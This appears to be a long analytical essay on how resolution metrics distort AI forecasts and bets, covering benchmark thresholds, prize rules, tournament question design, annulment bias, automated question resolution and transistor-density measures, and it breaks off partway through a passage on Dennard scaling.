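# How the choice of resolution metric distorts forecasts and bets on AI progress

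## What a resolution metric is and how it can part from its target

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give the probability that something will happen by a certain date. Researchers collect these probabilities in tournaments and surveys, and traders bet on them. Before anyone can score a forecast or pay out a bet, someone has to establish whether the event happened. Question writers therefore add resolution criteria, the written rules for when the answer counts as yes, no or a given number. These rules rely on a resolution metric, which is a measured quantity (such as a test score or the price of a chip) together with its source and the level it has to reach. The metric stands in for the target, which is what the reader of the forecast wants to know about. The metric can diverge from the target, and then a good forecast of the metric is a poor forecast of the target.

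The question "Will AI reach expert level in mathematics by 2027?" cannot be settled as written. Even "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or, as assumed here, before it ends. The question's writer still has to choose a target, a proxy, a threshold, a source for the proxy's value and a judge.

### From target to judge

AI has already reached "expert level" in mathematics if the term means proving theorems that human experts could not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. A university planning its hiring might mean something stricter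 by "expert level", such as an AI system that does the whole job of a research mathematician, from picking the problem to explaining the answer, without human guidance. The Riemann proof doesn't settle whether AI can do that, because Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude far outpaced him, in a letter quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Loose targets are common in this field. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* mentions a forecaster who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

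If the author wants the stricter target, which nothing measures directly, they need a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place. One candidate is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a benchmark of 43 exceptionally difficult problems, part of a larger set in which a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model may reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. A computer can do the marking, which leaves little room for dispute about the score.

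A more distant proxy is training compute, the total number of operations that all chips perform over all the days of a model's training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the rate per second, so a chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. FLOP counts also depend on conventions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* points out that the operations may be on 64-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and that people can count a multiplication followed by an addition as one FLOP or as two.

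The question's author must also choose a threshold, which the idea of an expert doesn't settle. A prediction market gives a sense of how much this choice matters. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 44 cents corresponds roughly to a 44% chance. (The match can be poor. Mowshowitz reports that the price on someone resolving P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 went from 5% to over 50% in about a week after the Riemann proof, and calls the jump an overreaction.) Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* splits the possible top scores at the end of 2026 into bands. In one snapshot, the prices of the bands from 60% upward added up to 73%, those from 70% upward to 43%, and those from 80% upward to 16%. Changing the threshold in a yes-or-no question from "at least 60%" to "at least 80%"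 would therefore turn a probable event into an unlikely one, with no change in the traders' beliefs about AI.

The question writer also has to specify the source of the figure, including the version if the source is a benchmark. Epoch AI released a revised FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and dropped 7. The Manifold market follows the updated version as long as the difficulty is comparable, while a question tied to the original list would resolve on different problems. A source may also fail to confirm the outcome. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile by a given date. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined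 to confirm the specifics, and the contract resolved no.

Finally, someone has to apply the resolution rules. A question could use the Millennium Prize Problems instead of a benchmark. These are seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute set aside $1 million for each in 2000. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to award the prizes and interpret the rules. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider a solution. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and announced the next day that it was valid,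 according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A question asking whether the proof is formally correct would therefore have resolved yes on 21 November 2026. A question asking whether Clay will have paid for it by the end of 2027 is almost certain to resolve no, because the two-year wait cannot be over by then unless the institute changes its rules.

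A question's wording can affect how it resolves as much as the choice of judge. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a large forecasting site, concerns the same seven problems but requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The question opened in October 2024, and the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* was asked when AI would "help solve" one of the problems. Claude's part in the Riemann proof surely counts as help. The same proof may not count under the Metaculus wording, because Alpöge steered some of the work and a file of Lean code is not a journal article.

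The wording explains only part of the gap between November 2026 and December 2035. Mowshowitz shows a Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis itself that was in the 2040s as late as July and still at about 2035 just before the proof (some forecasters had probably not updated their entries for a while). That forecast was late mostly because forecasters misjudged how fast AI was moving. The extra conditions also push the date later, and a reader who sees only the median can't tell how much each factor contributes.

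### How far the probability moves

A little arithmetic separates the two. Let E be the target event, here an AI system that can do a research mathematician's whole job by the end of 2027. Let s be the chance that the question resolves yes if E happens, and f the chance that it resolves yes if E does not happen. Then

P(resolves yes) = s·P(E) + f·(1 − P(E)).

The first term covers the worlds in which the target event happens and the metric registers it. The second covers false alarms, in which the metric registers an event that didn't happen. The formula assumes that the question resolves to yes or no and isn't annulled (cancelled without a score). Metaculus, for example, annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 item in its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*.

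Suppose a forecaster believes that P(E) is 0.6. Such a system would probably reach the benchmark threshold, but its owner might not submit it in time, or might keep it private, so put s at 0.7. A system that falls short of the whole job could still pass, because the test contains only problems with a short checkable answer. Put f at 0.05. These numbers are made up for the arithmetic. They give

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44.

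Suppose expert-level AI, the target event, has a 60% chance of happening, but the question has a 44% chance of resolving yes. A forecaster who estimates both chances accurately is right to enter 44%. A reader who takes that figure as the chance of expert-level AI will conclude that it is less likely than not, although the forecaster thinks the opposite.

A forecaster who enters 60% instead should expect a worse score under the usual scoring rules. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. A forecast of 44% scores 0.56² = 0.314 if the answer is yes and 0.44² = 0.194 if it is no. If the true chance is 44%, the forecaster can expect an average of 0.246 from entering 44% and 0.272 from entering 60%. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected scores by accounting for the details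 of the metric, including the small print.

Gil describes the same conflict in terms of who loses. If forecasters foresee that a question's wording and its intent will give different answers, they forecast the wording, and the asker loses information. If they forecast the intent instead, the asker gets what they wanted and the forecasters take the loss. Gil thinks the missile contract was an example of the second case. Traders had priced it as if a launch would be confirmed, so their prices were informative about launches, but some of them lost money on a launch they had predicted correctly.

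A reader who knows s and f can calculate P(E) from the forecast, since P(E) = (P(resolves yes) − f)/(s − f). The numbers above give (0.44 − 0.05)/0.65 = 0.6. But question pages hardly ever state s and f, and the answer is sensitive to them. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a forecast of 44% implies a P(E) of 43%, so the reader can take the forecast at face value. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.02, the same forecast implies 88%.

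The direction of the error also depends on P(E). With s = 0.7 and f = 0.05, the misses and false alarms cancel when P(E) is about 14%. Above that, the metric understates the target's probability, and below it, the metric overstates it, so a target with a 5% chance comes out at about 8%. A yes is also stronger evidence than a no. E happened in 42 of the 44 worlds with a yes, but it also happened in 18 of the 56 worlds with a no, so a no still leaves a 32% chance that E occurred.

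### Where the gap comes from

Four different things pull s below 1 or push f above 0, and they call for different repairs.

The proxy may measure something other than the target. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Clay problems, settled the problem as written but not the version many experts had in mind. For anyone who cared about the experts' version, a question about the problem as written would have resolved yes without the target being met.

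The wording may be ambiguous. Gil's example is a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. The bet needed an arbiter because the two sides had never defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". But some looseness can help when tight wording would miss the point, because a trusted arbiter can rule by the spirit of the question.

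The proxy may drift, meaning that how closely it follows its target changes over time. A 60% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 in May 2026 and a 60% score in July came from different sets of problems, some with corrected answers. Drift makes s and f depend on the date, so values that were about right when the question opened may be wrong when it closes.

People may also act on the proxy because someone rewards it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. According to an account that Gil quotes, while a market was open on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, someone went on his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered him more.

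Better wording fixes the ambiguity but not the other three problems, because a precise question can still be about the wrong quantity. Tightening the rules can also make matters worse, as happened when the missile contract required a single source.

### Right for one purpose, wrong for another

No setting of s and f suits everybody. Someone who wants early warning of a powerful AI system needs a high s, since a miss may do serious harm, and can accept some false alarms. A prize-giver can wait longer but needs f close to zero.

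The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules suit its prize because they are a sensible guard against paying $1 million for an argument that mathematicians have not yet digested. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published two weeks after the Riemann announcement, acknowledged that a proof had been found and formally verified. It added that the principles behind the rules concern broad acceptance as well as correctness, and that the unhurried pace of evaluation remains valuable. According to the latest entry in MathWorld, an online reference work, the institute still listed the problem as active. The award would be a terrible metric for dating what AI can do, since it is at least two years late by design.

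A benchmark score can be useful in the same restricted way. An engineer choosing between two models this month needs both tested on the same problems and scored the same way, but hardly needs to know whether a score of 70% amounts to expertise. If the counting convention is fixed, an analyst can use FLOP per dollar to turn a guess about budgets ($100 million, $1 billion) into a guess about the size of the largest training run. Whether the resulting model could do a mathematician's job requires a separate estimate, with its own s and f.

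## What forecasting tournaments have taught about ambiguous and narrow questions

Organisers of forecasting tournaments faced the gap between metric and target well before they had many questions about AI. Entrants in a tournament give probabilities for many questions and are scored on accuracy, so organisers need questions that settle soon and without argument. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched the best-known tournament, on world events, in 2011. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* reports that it included 500 questions and drew over a million forecasts in four years. A typical question was whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

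### Rigour against relevance

Winning a forecasting tournament did not show that its questions were worth answering. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question can be settled within a set time, with no room for debate about who was right. A relevant question bears on something policymakers care about, such as whether the eurozone is stable. Tetlock said that questions that broad could not go into a tournament. A question about Spanish bond yields could, but the answer is weak evidence of whether the eurozone is stable. Some critics compared the tournaments to a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

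Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, apply the trade-off to threats to humanity's survival. Questions about early indicators resolve fast, but people can dispute their relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act. The paper recommends a portfolio with both kinds of question. It also mentions the criticism that the early tournaments were games of "trivial pursuits", and cites Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2017) for a partial rebuttal. The same book is cited for the idea of grouping several small questions that informed observers regard as early signs of one large outcome, which implies that a single small question provides little information.

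AI questions illustrate the trade-off. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock listed possible signs of an AI-driven "4th industrial revolution", including the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and the automation of half of all accounting jobs by 2020. Anyone could check who won the match, but playing Go is very different from office work. The accounting item is much closer to what a reader would want to know, but it is unclear whether a job counts as automated if software does 70% of an accountant's tasks and the accountant signs off the rest.

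Question writers use the clairvoyance test to catch wording like that. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see every future event could answer it at once, without asking what the writer meant. The accounting question fails, and "Will AlphaGo win its match against Lee Sedol?" passes. A question about next year's baseball champions also passes, because the test covers only the wording. The test also assumes a judge who sees everything, but real judges depend on what someone publishes. The North Korean missile contract could have passed the test, and it still resolved no after a launch.

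Relevance is harder to test. Karger and colleagues propose a measure they call the evidence ratio. Forecasters estimate the probability of a large outcome X twice, once supposing that a smaller event A happens and once supposing that it doesn't. Then

evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average spread),

where the average spread is the mean of the two standard deviations of the forecasters' estimates, one for each supposition, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In Karger and colleagues' illustration, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. The probability of X is 45% with A and 10% without it. If the average spread is 10 percentage points, the ratio is about 0.35/0.10 = 3.5. When A is instead the Boston Red Sox winning the 2030 World Series, X has a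 probability of 15% either way and the ratio is zero. The measure has an obvious weakness, since it records what forecasters believe about the link between A and X. A panel that wrongly thinks programming scores foretell growth will rate the programming question highly.

Organisers can also make questions somewhat more relevant by setting longer horizons. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment started a tournament in 2017 in which the average question had a horizon of 521 days, about four times as long as in the Good Judgment Project. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* reports that the best 2% of forecasters outperformed the rest by nearly the same margin as in the Good Judgment Project. This suggests that skill still matters over the longer horizon, but not that the forecasts were equally accurate. A horizon of 521 days is also still short for a question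 about AI taking over most office work.

AI forecasting tournaments have tended to ask about numbers that someone can look up. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) doubts the relevance of several of these numbers. Some questions used a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips that most AI training depends on. Others counted new papers over about six months, a figure that may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere complains that hardly any of the same tournament's questions were tied to a decision someone had to make.

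### Six ways for a question to fail

The AI Forecasting Dictionary, a project to standardise the terms in questions about AI, lists six common failures of forecasting questions in its *Best practices for question writing*. The most obvious is ambiguity, which affects terms like "hardcoded knowledge" (roughly, what programmers write into a system by hand) as well as "AGI".

A question is underspecified when its rules don't cover a possible outcome. The Dictionary gives the example of a question that resolves yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article found that the software made fewer errors than people in a few settings but more in most others, the judge would have no rule to apply.

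A spurious resolution occurs when an event satisfies a question's wording but not its intention. The question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would have resolved yes if the US government had taken over Ford to save car manufacturing, because Ford had a research division for self-driving cars. Such cases raise f, which in the earlier formula is the chance of a yes without the target event.

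A trivial pathway is a cause that has little to do with the target but decides most of the outcome. The Dictionary mentions a question about when an AI system without hardcoded knowledge will be superhuman at the video game Angry Birds. Few researchers cared about the yearly competition, so the answer depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. Suppose a sceptic and an optimist both think there is a 20% chance that anyone makes a serious attempt, but the sceptic gives such an attempt a 30% chance of success and the optimist gives it 90%. The sceptic should forecast 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% and the optimist 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Their 60-point disagreement about AI becomes a 12-point gap on the question. If a new prize raises the chance of an attempt to 60%, the sceptic's forecast rises to 18%, even though their view of what AI can do hasn't changed.

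When labs put heavy effort into a popular test, the effect on scores is hard to judge, even if everybody knows about the effort. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding tasks. Some forecasters expected fast progress because many labs tune their models to do well on it. This and other arguments led to forecasts near 90%, but the top score was closer to 80%.

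Badly chosen parameters make a question's answer uninteresting. A question about when machines could do 100% of jobs may not resolve until they can do some odd job (the Dictionary suggests underwater basket weaving), while 99.999% might come much sooner. Forecasting whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion is not useful, because the answer is almost certainly yes. The Dictionary recommends choosing values that maximise uncertainty. In information theory, the answer to a question with a 50% chance of yes carries one bit, and the answer to one with a 99% chance carries 0.08 bits on average. The Dictionary's advice is good for comparing forecasters but less good for monitoring disasters, where the reader may want to know about a 1% chance.

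Forecasters face bad incentives when the answer that scores best differs from what they believe. On "Will the world end in 2024?", forecasters did best to enter the lowest probability allowed, because nobody could collect a reward for a correct yes. Sempere gives a similar example with a good outcome. If AI brings unimaginable wealth, a prize for having predicted it will be worth very little, so forecasters have an incentive to bet on no.

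The clairvoyance test would catch the ambiguous and underspecified questions, but a clairvoyant could answer the others immediately, including the one about Ford. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that forecasters will answer the question as written. Tetlock recalls a question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views treated it as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and said no. The investigators found evidence of polonium, which could have got there in several ways.

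### The price of precision

Sempere argues that these problems make AI a poor fit for forecasting, because its central concepts take a lot of work to define precisely. Question writers can leave a concept loose and accept that forecasters will interpret it differently, or they can do the work of defining it. Sempere likes neither option. Sempere's forecasting group, for example, defined a "leading lab" as one that has, within the past two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This avoids a fixed list of companies, which a newcomer could make obsolete, but it works only as long as someone publishes the size of the largest runs, and they may stop.

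Financial measures are no easier to define. An AI company may raise $1 billion from its chip and cloud suppliers and pay the same $1 billion back to them for equipment, which leaves the real price of its computing power unclear. Automation is also hard to measure, because a restaurant owner may design a new menu that suits machines instead of automating the old kitchen. A question about the share of work automated needs a rule for whether this counts as automating the cooks' jobs or as replacing the restaurant with something else.

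Loosely worded questions can still help if a trusted arbiter resolves them, and Sempere notes that the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket have experimented with underspecified questions. In the earlier example, where expert-level AI had a 60% chance of having arrived, a no on the strict question left a 32% chance that it had. Suppose a loose question with a good judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. A no would then leave a 14% chance, and a yes would be almost as convincing as on the strict question, implying a 93% chance instead of 95%.

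Those figures depend on the forecasters and the judge reading the question the same way. Suppose half the forecasters take "human-level AI" to mean passing written exams and answer 90%, while the other half take it to mean doing any office job and answer 20%. The average, 55%, doesn't estimate the chance of either outcome. Metaculus similarly argues against loose questions because, when careful readers interpret them differently, the forecasts give poor information and someone gets an undeserved bad score. Loose wording probably works best in a small group that knows its judge.

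### How cancelled questions bias a record

Metaculus administrators can close a question without a yes or a no. They resolve it as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question is not. They don't score forecasts in either case, which is fair to the forecasters but can mislead anyone who later reads the record, because it leaves out the messy outcomes.

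Consider a question on whether an AI system will keep a company's accounts for a year without human help. A failure will probably be obvious. A success may well be messy, because someone will remember that an employee restarted the system in March and will argue that this was help. Let p be the chance that the event happens as the writer meant it. Let k₁ be the chance that the question settles if the event happens, and k₀ the chance that it settles if the event doesn't. If settled questions get the right answer, then

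P(yes | question settles) = k₁·p / (k₁·p + k₀·(1 − p)).

Take p = 0.5, k₁ = 0.6 and k₀ = 0.95, all invented for the example. The result is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.475) = 39%.

At the same rates, the event happens in 100 out of 200 such questions. The organisers cancel 40 of those and score 60. Of the 100 questions where it doesn't happen, they cancel 5 and score 95, so 60 of the 155 scored questions resolve yes. Forecasters who entered 50% every time were right about the chance of the event, but the scored questions make them look too optimistic about AI. Those who foresee the cancellations will enter 39% and can expect a slightly better Brier score (0.237 instead of 0.25). A reader who takes their 39% as the chance of the event will be 11 points too low.

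This bias arises only when organisers cancel one kind of outcome more often than the other, because cancelling multiplies the odds of a yes by k₁/k₀. The bias is worst when a question has no clear way to resolve no, so that it can realistically end only in a yes or an annulment. Metaculus warns that such questions are biased. With k₀ = 0 the formula gives 100% for any p above zero, so even a forecaster who thinks the event has a 5% chance should enter the highest number allowed.

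Unfinished questions can have a similar effect. In Prieto's analysis, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Many of the other 42 were probably still open, since some questions looked more than six years ahead. A yes-or-no question with a 2030 deadline can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until 2030, so an early tally of such questions will contain too many yeses.

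### How often questions break

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often this happens when language models write and resolve the questions. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and added resolution criteria. They were told to write questions that would resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Other agents then graded each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an agent could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, or about one in nine. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved these questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resolved the 131 on which the copies disagreed.

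A human expert resolved a random 100 of the questions and found four errors. The system had answered two questions wrongly and failed to annul two others. The expert would have annulled three in total, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary figures.

To turn these counts into rates, Bosse and colleagues treated every rate as equally likely beforehand, which amounts to adding one to the count and two to the sample size. The annulment rate is then 4/102 = 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), and the error rate is 5/102 = 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Hired forecasters also judged 149 of the filtered questions, rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

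Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% at Metaculus and conclude that their system matches or beats human question writers. The comparison favors the system because its questions covered only about the next three months, while Metaculus also hosts much longer ones and finds that good questions are harder to write over longer horizons. The interval around the 3.9% also includes 8%. None of the 12 question topics was AI (they ranged from court cases to hurricanes), so the rate for AI questions with deadlines years away could be much higher.

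The automated judges also annulled too few questions: 5 out of 1,499, when the expert's check suggests that about 45 should have been annulled. Without Opus 4.5 they would have annulled none, because Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. The judges also had trouble with obscure events. The Gemini agents gave the wrong answer on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because finding nothing in a web search doesn't prove that nothing happened. A judge like this reduces annulment bias but records wrong answers instead.

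An annulment rate of 8% limits how far cancellations can distort a record. If events happen in 50% of cases, the rate among scored questions would be (50 − 8)/92 = 46% if every cancelled question would have been a yes, and 50/92 = 54% if every one would have been a no. The distortion can be proportionally larger for rare events. With a true rate of 10%, the rate among scored questions could be anything from 2% to 11%, so cancelling a few disputed successes could remove most of the yeses from a record of unlikely AI milestones.

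## Transistor density, speed and energy per operation

Forecasters use computer hardware as a proxy for AI progress because faster and cheaper chips let developers train larger models. Moore's law, the best-known forecast in computing, has lasted for sixty years partly because people kept changing what it measures. They did so even though engineers can count the transistors on a chip, time its clock and measure the power it draws, which should make questions about hardware easier to settle than questions about whether AI can do an accountant's job.

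### What Moore predicted

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip holds many of them, along with other components, on one piece of silicon. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but it also raises the chance that a flaw ruins the whole circuit. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he forecast that it would be 65,000 in 1975. Because the forecast was for the number that minimized cost per component, a chip with more components would not have counted if each one cost more.

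Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) plotted the component counts of the most complex chips. Doubling every year since 1959 implied growth of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which left a factor of about 100 for cleverer use of the space. Moore thought that using the space better could add only another factor of four, and forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

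Moore's forecast was right about the doubling time in the late 1970s but too optimistic about the number of components per chip, so a question about it would have resolved differently depending on which was measured. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that Moore expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the remaining gains from clever design by about 1980. Instead, the chips failed because background radiation disrupted them, and growth slowed almost at once.

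Later versions of Moore's law refer to other quantities. Mollick finds that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and quotes a business journal's version in which chip performance doubles every 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives 1,024-fold growth, every 18 months 102-fold, every 24 months 32-fold and every 26 months 25-fold. A measure that grew 30-fold in a decade would be far below the 18-month rate, slightly below the 24-month rate and above the 26-month rate, so whether Moore's law still holds depends on which quantity and rate are meant.

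Cost per transistor, which is close to what Moore first cared about, now shows the least progress of these measures. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that one version of the "3-nanometre" process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, fits about 56% more transistors into the same area than the previous process but costs about 35% more. A dollar therefore buys only about 15% more transistors, the weakest gain for a major process in over 50 years.

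TSMC's move from 3-nanometre to "2-nanometre" chips may increase transistor density but also make each transistor more expensive, so a bet on rising density could win while a bet on falling cost lost. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, discusses a rumour that TSMC would charge $30,000 for each 2-nanometre wafer, the silicon disc from which a manufacturer cuts chips, when a 3-nanometre wafer cost less than $20,000. TSMC puts the density gain at just over 15%, so at those prices each transistor would cost about 30% more. Jones expects a lower price, but even if a 3-nanometre wafer cost the full $20,000, a 2-nanometre price above about $23,000 would make each transistor more expensive.

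### Node names and measured density

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, called a node, after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that until the mid-1990s the number matched both the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both lengths by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7² = 0.49) and so doubled density. The two lengths later diverged, and the gate was shorter than the node's name implied at 130 nanometres (70 nanometres) but longer at Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011 (26 nanometres).

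Anyone who still reads the names as lengths will expect density to grow far more than it does. If they were lengths, density would grow with the square of their ratio. The middle column below shows that growth for TSMC's last three steps. In the right column, the first two gains are for logic, the circuits that calculate, and come from the chip-analysis site Angstronomics. The last is TSMC's own figure for a whole chip.

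| Step at TSMC | Gain implied by the names | Reported density gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 1.96× | 1.52× |
| 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E version) | 2.78× | 1.56× |
| 3 nm (N3E) to 2 nm | 2.25× | just over 1.15× |

Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area doesn't give a fair comparison between processes either, because the result depends on what the designer put on the chip. Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, therefore proposed that the industry return to an older formula. Bohr, then a senior engineer at Intel, wanted every chipmaker to publish

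density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area).

A NAND gate is a simple logic circuit with four transistors, and a scan flip-flop is a larger circuit that stores a bit. The weights reflect how common small and large circuits are in typical designs.

Angstronomics applied the formula to TSMC's 5-nanometre process, using microscope images of an Apple phone chip. Rows of circuits were 210 nanometres high, and transistor gates repeated every 51 nanometres. A NAND gate has four transistors and is three of these 51-nanometre steps wide, so it covers 0.0321 square micrometres, which gives 124.5 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop has 32 transistors in 19 steps, which gives 157.3 million. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 124.5 + 0.4 × 157.3 = 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre.

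For years, people put TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about 171 million transistors per square millimetre, by multiplying the density of the 7-nanometre process by TSMC's claimed improvement of about 1.8 times. TSMC had based that claim on the area of a complete processor core, which depends on how fast designers want the core to be. Apple's first 5-nanometre chip had 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre. Even Bohr's formula gives only 92.3 million if the designer uses the larger, faster circuits the process also offers. A question asking whether the process exceeds 150 million would have resolved yes on the commonly quoted figure and no on any of the measured ones.

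Secrecy makes the newest processes even harder to compare. Jones complains that TSMC's technical paper on its 2-nanometre process, N2, gave none of the distances needed for the formula. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, estimated 313 million for N2 and 238 million for Intel's rival 18A process before products had shipped. By September 2025, The Component Club's *Rapidus May Have Surpassed Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) was relaying reports of 236 million for N2 and 184 million for 18A. N2 went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025, so a question asking whether any process in production by the end of that year exceeds 250 million could defensibly be resolved as yes or no, depending on which estimate is used.

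News coverage can add further errors. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made for Huawei. The chip's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, about 10% tighter than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest processor. By Bohr's formula, however, SMIC's process is 38% less dense than Intel's 18A. (SMIC's figure of about 114 million then implies 184 million for Intel, in line with the lower of the two estimates above.) TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reported the tighter spacing as "10% higher transistor density" than Intel. A question that relies on press reports could resolve incorrectly because of that mistake.

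Huawei counts density differently in its own plans. Its target for 2031 is 295 million transistors per square millimetre, which it aims to reach by stacking layers of circuits and counting the transistors in every layer over the same area of the package. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that the same method gives 460 million for a 2026 chip from the American company AMD. Both numbers are legitimate, but a question about whether China is catching up needs to use the same counting method for every company.

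Bohr wanted chipmakers to report on-chip memory separately, because the ratio of memory to logic varies widely from chip to chip. Memory has also shrunk more slowly than logic in recent processes. Processors keep data they need quickly in static random-access memory (SRAM), which stores each bit in a small cell of transistors. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in TSMC's N3E process was the same size as in the 5-nanometre process, at 0.021 square micrometres. In its example, a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, shrinks from 56 to 44 square millimetres between the two generations, but the SRAM still takes up 12.58 square millimetres, so its share of the area grows from 22.5% to nearly 30%. If the SRAM stayed that size, the chip could become at most about 4.5 times as dense as the 5-nanometre version, even if the logic shrank to nothing.

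Whether SRAM has started to shrink again depends on whether you measure the cell or the whole block of memory. Before TSMC presented N2, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported that the cell had shrunk to about 0.0175 square micrometres. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, later reported that the cell was 0.021 square micrometres, the same as before, but that memory density had risen 10% because TSMC had reduced the supporting circuits around the cells.

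### Why speed and energy parted from density

For about three decades, forecasters could be careless about choosing between density, speed and energy, because all three improved together. The reason is in Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, which set out rules for shrinking a transistor. A working circuit repeatedly charges and discharges its parts, and the power this takes, called dynamic power, follows

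power ∝ C·V²·f.

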